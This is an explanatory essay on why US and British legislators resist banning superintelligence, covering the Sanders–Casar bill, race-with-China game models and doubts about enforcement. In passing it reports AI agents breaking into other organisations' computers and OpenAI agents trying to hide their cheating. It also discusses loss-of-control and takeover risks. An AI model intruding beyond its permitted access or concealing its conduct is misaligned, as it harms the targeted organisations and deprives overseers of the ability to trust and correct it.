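# Why legislators and officials resist prohibiting superintelligence

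## What a ban on superintelligence would do, and who declines to back it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, but several AI companies hope to build it. Since 2025 a loose movement of scientists, campaigners and a small number of legislators has asked governments to forbid its development. Most people polled in the United States and Britain are wary of the technology, yet few lawmakers or ministers support a legal ban. A US bill to impose one has been in committee since September 2026 without a vote, and the British government has rejected a similar proposal. Those who decline to support a ban cite competition with China, the difficulty of enforcement, the growth they expect from AI, and doubt that superintelligence is near. Their critics suggest other reasons, including fear of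 ridicule, industry lobbying and campaign money.

### Bans, pauses and pacing

People often confuse superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as a step beyond AGI and both as still theoretical.

A ban, or prohibition, is a law or treaty that forbids building superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt, and it can cover far more than superintelligence. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. Pacing slows work on the most capable ("frontier") systems under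 rules or an agreement, but does not stop it. The heads of several AI companies have proposed something like this. A company can also halt its own work, as Anthropic did in late 2026 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), but such a halt binds nobody else and the company can end it at any time.

Public demands have hardened over three years. In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites the letter as a precedent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus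 that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The statement was a few lines long and named no agency, set no penalty and gave no definition that a court could apply.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

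Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, tried to supply those. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. They were responding to a run of incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office also noted that all three companies had once promised to halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to back up the promise.

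How much the bill forbids depends on its definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors have published two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar published on the day of the announcement, counted any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, is narrower, requiring a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". A system that matches people is AGI on the usual definition, so the first wording would have banned AGI too, and a strict reader might have applied it to products already on sale. Both versions also count any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

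The ban has no end date, and it covers more than superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it also applies to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. He singled out as a target recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Parts of the ban could apply early. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and a regulator might well call that deception.

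Since nobody has built superintelligence, the bill's pause would affect companies before its ban did. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, says the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither of the sponsors' short descriptions gives a figure, so this one deserves some caution. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI.

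Once the pause ended, developers would have to file a plan with the department before starting on a covered system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. The department, with a board of expert advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that permanently dissolves the company and cancels its charter (MeriTalk, 2026).

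The last part of the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. The domestic prohibition would not depend on any of this. The bill is therefore a unilateral ban, meaning one that a country adopts whether or not its rivals do, though its declared goal is a worldwide ban.

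A legislator who sponsors this bill therefore accepts a permanent prohibition, a halt to commercial work already under way, a new federal department and long prison terms. Landes similarly complains about headlines that conflate the pause, the regulator and the ban. So declining to sponsor the bill is weak evidence of what a member thinks of superintelligence, because someone could want it banned but object to the new department.

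The Associated Press reported that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. But the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill in September, had not acted on it by early December, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

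Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor on 2 December. The declaration has no legal force, because the National Emergencies Act reserves that power for the president. His plan to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers, matters more. He has to reintroduce it in any case, since bills lapse when a Congress ends. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) names Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, as a backer of similar proposals. After the midterm elections, Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona also called for a permanent ban.

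The change of majority gives the bill limited help. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which would let him hold hearings on AI, but in 2026 the bill went to a different committee. A bill that passed both chambers would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a counterpart in the House of Commons. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor and restrict work that leads towards them. It would also create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global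 ban.

The British bill defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses rather than by comparing it with human ability. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers systems that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because they can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities responsible for it. A system with one narrow but dangerous ability might therefore qualify, while a highly capable but harmless one would not. The American and British bills could thus ban different systems under the same name.

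Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, so it comes from an individual MP and has no claim on government time. Such bills rarely become law. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would get little further without ministers' support. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

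### How lawmakers decline

Legislators and officials decline to back a ban in at least four ways: they oppose it openly, prefer weaker measures, support it only if there is a worldwide agreement, or say nothing. These positions overlap, and one person can move between them.

Trump is the most openly opposed. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI" (quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*) and said that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. But in the same speech he announced that federal documents would henceforth use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have been defending AI in general and have no view on systems that surpass humans. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, opposes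 a different part of the bill. Three weeks before Trump's speech, he co-hosted a G20 meeting whose members endorsed principles that, as Forkast describes them, advise against new regulators specific to AI. Someone who holds that view could still accept the ban itself if existing agencies enforced it.

A larger group favours weaker measures. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the same weeks, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both are Democrats with possible presidential ambitions. Supporting these measures does not show that an official opposes a ban. Brendan Steinhauser,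 who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and holds no office, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

The British government also belongs in this group, although it flatly refused Sobel's supporters. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). His remedy was the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and gathers evidence about their risks. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described the summer's incidents to the Commons in some detail but insisted that Britain should develop the most advanced AI. The government also rejected a weaker measure that Sobel had proposed as an amendment to another bill, a "kill switch" power to shut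 AI systems down in an emergency.

Others give priority to agreement between states. Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to focus on AI safety during Xi's visit to Washington in September. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, he called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence. Neither statement rules out a domestic ban, so neither is enough to call its author an opponent. Casar said he had met people, including some in the tech industry, who take the stricter position that the United States should not stop unless others do. They may fully share the sponsors' aim, since Sanders and Casar also want a global ban, but they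 disagree about who should stop first.

Silence is probably the most common response, and it is the hardest to interpret. Congress has 535 voting members, and because neither chamber has voted on the bill, most of them have never had to take a position. In Britain, the signatories of the letter to Burnham are a small fraction of a Parliament with 650 MPs and hundreds of peers. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. That is considerably more than signed for the ban, though the two lists may come from different dates. Members on neither list might be uninformed or indifferent, or they might privately agree and be waiting for someone else to go first.

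### Stated reasons and motives

A stated reason is what an official says in public to explain a position, and a motive is what actually moves the official. Stated reasons are evidence of motives, because politicians often say what they think, but they are not proof. Politicians choose reasons that their audience will respect, and "we would lose to China" is easier to say aloud than "my donors would object" or "I would look foolish". A politician may also have several motives, each sufficient alone, so the stated one could be sincere and removing it would still not change the politician's position.

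Critics' accounts of motive need the same scrutiny. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". This is an opponent's guess, although Trump's promise at the United Nations not to stifle the growth of something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" lends it some support. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes a speech in which Sanders urged Congress to stand up to what he called hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying. Money on that scale is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish that a given member would have acted otherwise without it, since donors also give to people who already agree with them.

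Private briefings can be one source of better evidence about why members stay silent. If a senator tells scientists in private that the danger is real but says nothing in public, disbelief is a poor explanation of the silence. However, reports of these briefings usually come from the campaigners who held them, and politicians may agree with visitors out of politeness.

Votes carry more political risk than statements, and they are most informative when a proposal removes the stated objection. If a member says that America must not stop alone, a bill whose ban took effect only once China had accepted the same terms would answer that objection, and a vote against it would suggest that the member had another reason. Congress has held no such vote. The kill switch amendment is a rough British equivalent. It would have created an emergency power without prohibiting anything, so ministers who objected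 only to prohibition might have welcomed it. They turned it down, which suggests that their reluctance extends to binding powers more generally, unless they had a separate objection to that amendment.

The third kind of evidence is how legislators and officials behave when pressures change or differ between places. Britain has no real counterpart to super PACs, the American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, yet its government also declines to back a ban. Such spending therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it may explain some of it in Washington. January 2027 will bring another test. During 2026, a Democrat who kept quiet could say that a bill with no chance of a hearing was not worth the trouble. From January, that member's party will decide which bills get hearings, though the member could still use the threat of a veto as an excuse.

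## The argument that a ban would let China win

One of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions on AI, according to Global News, is that development would slow in the United States while China carried on. Applied to a ban on superintelligence, the argument has three premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain decisive power over the rest.
2. If the United States stops, China will build it.
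3. Chinese control of superintelligence would be worse than the risk of building it.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has good reason to oppose a ban that binds only Americans. Politicians usually state the conclusion without the premises. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who criticise the argument, give one of its fullest statements in *The Manhattan Trap*. They ask what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability would have to be sudden, because a rival could match a gradual improvement with its own programme. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons could not be forced to submit.

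Strategists disagree about whether any AI could do that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report fears that an AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would frustrate even a superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

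The claim about China is a prediction of what would happen after an American halt. China could have no interest in superintelligence today and still build it in ten years if nobody else had. Evidence about its current aims is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the prediction is correct.

The last premise compares two bad outcomes, so it depends on how likely each is as well as how bad. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington believes that an American superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if America holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If Washington also regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it should build, since 10% is less than 20%. But someone who thought Chinese dominance less than half as bad as extinction might conclude the opposite from the same probabilities. In a strategy paper quoted by Rendall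 and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test burning off the atmosphere.

### From a commission's proposal to a president's slogan

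The argument entered American politics in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay that compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, partly so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety when development became dangerous. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In December, Katzke and Futerman thought that this view was gaining influence but had not yet changed policy much. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing to superintelligence.

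In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance applied the argument to pausing AI in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. He did not deny the danger or rule out a pause.

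Later that year the administration titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. The commission had argued from the race that the government should fund and direct a programme, whereas the administration cited it as a reason for the government not to interfere with the companies.

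In September 2026 Trump reduced the argument to a slogan. In the middle of the month he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and on 22 September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Trump habitually calls all AI "superintelligence", so he may have meant the same thing both times.

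Trump's interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November, is more informative. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Douthat, who conducted this interview too, reminded him that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump replied that China would have the technology, that the risk was less real than people said, and that it could be managed. He said he did not mind guardrails, provided that they did not leave America a distant second to a China that had none. Douthat pointed out that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump therefore disputes the 10% figure, rather than arguing that a risk that large is worth taking to beat China. In September he had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.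 The smaller the risk, the easier it is to defend the comparison in the third premise.

The argument applies less well to Britain. Trump told Douthat that only America and China were in the contest, and most of the models below also have two players. A British ban would hardly affect whether America or China won, so a minister in London who opposes a ban needs another reason, such as the loss of investment or of influence over the United States.

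### A two-country example

A constructed example shows how much the argument depends on the size of the risk. Two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or to stop. Winning is worth +100 and losing −100. A catastrophe, in which nobody controls the system, is worth −1,000 to each country. If both stop, both get 0. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is *p*, and each country wins half the time when there is no catastrophe. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk falls to 0.8*p* because a country without a rival has less reason to hurry.

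When *p* = 5% and both countries race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, so each country expects 5% of −1,000, which is −50. If only one country races, the risk is 4%. The country that races expects 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 56, and the country that stopped expects 0.96 × (−100) − 0.04 × 1,000 = −136. The other rows use the same calculations with higher risks.

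| Risk if both race | Rival stops: race | Rival stops: stop | Rival races: race | Rival races: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 | 0 | −50 | −136 |
| 20% | −76 | 0 | −200 | −244 |
| 40% | −252 | 0 | −400 | −388 |

At 5%, racing is best whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and end up with −50, though both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would benefit both countries, but each could gain 56 by breaking it, so the treaty would need penalties larger than that gain.

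At 20%, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by copying the other. A country that races when its rival has stopped gets −76 instead of 0, and one that stops while its rival races gets −244 instead of −200. An agreed ban can hold because neither side gains by breaking it, but a unilateral ban that China ignores leaves the United States worse off than racing would.

At 40%, stopping is the best choice whether or not the rival races, though only by a small margin if it does. A unilateral ban then makes sense even if China ignores it.

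The behaviour changes at risks of about 11% and 36%, so an official who accepted the 10% risk that Douthat put to Trump could still defend racing on these numbers. But that official would have to admit that each country would be 100 points better off if both stopped.

The payoffs are invented, and changing them shows which disagreements matter. If losing to China were as bad as a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000, then racing against a racing rival would be better than stopping at any risk short of certainty, and the case for a unilateral ban would disappear. The 11% threshold would stay the same, because a country whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason against stopping alone, but not against a ban that China keeps.

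The example also assumes that a halt by one country does little for safety. If a unilateral halt cut the risk in half, the two thresholds would meet at about 18%, and above that a country should stop whatever its rival did. Supporters of a unilateral ban have reason to argue that the leading country is also the main source of danger, because that would make a reduction of roughly that size more plausible.

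### What the published models add

Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the level of "enmity" to the other teams, where enmity also runs from 0 to 1. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

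In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and each gains as much from dropping all precautions as from having the highest possible capability instead of none. The formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 67% if everyone's capability is public, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. If the teams have no information about capability, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

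In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors, up to full safety. A leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, because the risks its pursuer would have to take to catch up are not worth taking. If Trump is right that America leads by a lot, then under this model he has a reason to slow down.

The model cannot settle whether a ban is rational, because no team in it has the option to stop. It also cannot represent a catastrophe as worse than victory by the most hated rival, since both are worth 0 at maximum enmity. In effect, the model assumes "Better dead than Red", or at least indifference between death and a rival's victory, and is used to predict how carefully the teams will race.

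Katzke and Futerman include stopping as an option for countries. In their illustration, two countries each get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a country that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. The 20% row shows the same pattern, which they argue follows from the race argument's own premises. A system that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. A rival that expected such a system might attack the data centres before the system was finished. The few people who controlled the system could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

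These are good reasons to think that racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow, but they do not quite establish a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman hold that even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough for each country to stop if it expects the other to. The 5% row is a counterexample, because both countries there prefer stopping together to racing together, but each would still rather race alone. Whether the real situation looks like that row or the next one depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control. They could reply that the danger of war and of a coup at home adds to the total risk. That may well be right, but their argument would then need an estimate of the total.

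They have a stronger case when they say that an agreement does not require certainty about the other side. In the case of a 20% risk, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 37% likely to do the same, but at a risk of 12% it would have to be 92% sure. People who worry less about AI therefore need much more assurance before signing an agreement, however much inspectors can provide.

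In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which countries can pause and a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys whose results vary widely. When two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about who can win, their formulas make it rational to keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is rational only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (30% of the value of winning), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

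Their model also has an outcome called Subversion, which the even contest above leaves out and which is close to what American officials say they fear. The leading country is frightened enough of a catastrophe and confident enough of its position to pause, while the country behind sees its only chance of overtaking and races. This happens when the gap between the two is large but the country behind is not frightened enough to pause as well. A big American lead therefore makes a pause easier for Washington but less attractive to Beijing.

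Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its mathematics holds up, but its claim that governments increasingly see the danger, making a moratorium more likely, is weaker. That claim relies on events such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The model depends on how the decision-maker perceives the danger, and the decision-maker in Washington has called an AI takeover a hoax. Roussel and colleagues also concede that they treat each country as a single actor, although a governing party also tries to win the next election.

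### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Nobody can observe what China would do after an American halt, so researchers have mostly asked whether it is racing now. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or actions to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly says in Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that he finds it hard to speak of a race when the two countries have such different goals for AI.

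In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the announcement when it attacked the Statement on Superintelligence and said that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, believes that America is ahead but that China is still close enough to think it can catch up.

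Alibaba's plan is a company's, and the Chinese state may not share it. But the American effort also belongs to companies, and Congress has not funded the Manhattan Project that the commission asked for. If Alibaba's roadmap does not count as China racing, OpenAI's ambitions should not count as America racing. The lack of visible secrecy is also ambiguous evidence, since a well-hidden programme would look the same from outside, though Katzke and Futerman think its data centres would be too large to hide.

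The evidence is consistent with China being a capable follower that wants to close the gap but has not obviously made superintelligence a national goal. This weakens the case for American haste more than it weakens the premise. China might keep going after the United States stopped, and reach superintelligence first. But if its progress depends on taking American technology, as the White House alleges, an American halt might slow it down by leaving less to take. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China may start to race because Washington keeps insisting that it already is.

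The American government does not seem to be acting as if it were in a race for survival. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. Officials who thought that superintelligence would decide which country ruled the other would presumably not let their rival buy the hardware. They may have allowed the sales because of commercial pressure or because they believe that dependence on American chips is good for America, but either reason suggests that the race is one consideration among several. Policy has since tightened somewhat. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

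### What the dialogue with China has produced

If each side does best by copying the other, talks between Washington and Beijing matter a good deal. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was a "protocol" to keep powerful models, in particular, away from non-state actors.

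The two governments formally announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that Xi liked Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects" the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but it continued to refer to artificial intelligence. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would trigger it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

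Even this would be hard to carry out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Both governments planned another round of talks for November. Around 10 November, Bessent said that work had begun, that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human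 control. Bessent said afterwards that America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, and that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes, and says the two men are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

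None of these announcements limits what either country may build. They are evidence against some critics' assumption that China refuses to discuss the dangers. Beijing has gone further in one respect, since its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, whereas Trump rejects global control. But Xi gives up nothing by supporting human control, and a government that was racing could say the same. Talks could do some harm if Armstrong and colleagues are right that rivals take more risks when they know how close the other is. In their model, the risk also falls as enmity does, so the effect of the dialogue may depend on whether each side learns more about the other's capabilities or about its intentions.

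### Who stops first

Sanders and Casar can reply that their bill addresses China, since it would require the new AI department to pursue international agreements alongside the State Department. Sanders accepts that the United States and China will ultimately have to cooperate to avoid the most dangerous AI, and he compares the task to nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

This shows that the sponsors considered China, but it does not address the objection that the United States would stop first. The American halt would begin when the bill became law, while negotiations could take years and might fail. The Cold War comparison supports this objection, because the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow bound both sides at once.

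The sponsors could give a better reply than their usual one. In the 20% case, if the United States stopped, China would do best to stop too, since racing alone would bring it −76 and stopping would bring it 0. If China would certainly race against a racing America, an American halt is worth trying if the chance that China follows is above 18%. Moving first can be a way out of a trust dilemma, but it works only if Beijing also thinks the risk is around 20%. A Chinese leadership that put the risk at 5% would see an American halt as an opportunity, and Washington cannot reliably tell which estimate Xi holds. The dialogue could give American officials some evidence on this.

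The history of biological weapons supports both sides of this argument. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international convention against them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

A conditional ban would avoid the problem of who stops first. Katzke and Futerman point out that in a trust dilemma, a credible promise to stop if the other side stops is enough to get the other side to cooperate. A ban that took effect only once China adopted a matching one would write that promise into law. The sponsors have a reason not to want this, because American companies could continue their work until then, and the incidents that prompted the bill all involved American systems. Legislators who object only to stopping first could introduce a conditional ban themselves, since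 it would not restrict the United States until China had acted.

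## Doubts that a ban could be defined, checked and enforced

An official who would welcome a joint halt by America and China may still doubt that anyone could enforce it. The House of Lords debated this on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer with support from ControlAI, asked about the government's plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The Commons has been slower to take up the subject. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported on 18 November that a Plaid Cymru MP would open the chamber's first debate on it.

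### The Lords debate

In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2026), Hunt argued that AI companies are racing because their competitors are, and that no government, including those of America and China, wants to lose control of its infrastructure and weapons. He therefore thought an agreement was possible, and he reminded doubters of the arms treaties of the 1980s and 1990s. He also recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep one alive for only two days. Lawmakers can therefore set a limit well before the technology reaches it.

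Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term. She said that while Trump was in the White House, the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct countries that tried. In the meantime, she wanted companies to report what they were building and submit to audits.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel, a doctor, said that moratoriums do not work, and preferred to cooperate with countries that had begun to regulate AI, such as South Korea and Australia. Neither explained why he thought a moratorium would fail, but each had only four minutes to speak.

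Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be much easier to hide. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and massive infrastructure that other countries can observe, he said, and North Korea still acquired them. He argued that a halt that bound only the West would therefore favour North Korea or al-Qaeda, and he feared that whoever built superintelligence first would take everything.

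The government prefers to regulate AI where people use it, through the existing regulators for sectors such as health and finance. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported a prohibition, replied that this would be too late, because nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended the existing approach, spoke at some length about growth, and did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium.

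If Clement-Jones is right, his argument also counts against the part of the Sanders and Casar bill that would have a new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. By the time the department found one, the system might be able to prevent its destruction. A ban would have to work during development, when the developers may not know what they are about to build.

### What a regulator would measure

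The 14-day rule works partly because its limit is a clear number, and superintelligence has no comparable threshold. Three days before the debate, the government told Hunt in reply to another question that the definition of superintelligence was still a matter of debate, as was whether anyone could achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

The American bill would ban systems that exceed human performance across most domains. To apply this test, a regulator would need a list of domains, an examination for each, and a decision about which humans to compare the system with. A system that beats the median adult in 17 of 20 domains and the best specialists in 6 would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with the median adult, but lawful if compared with the specialists. The sponsors' short descriptions do not specify which comparison applies.

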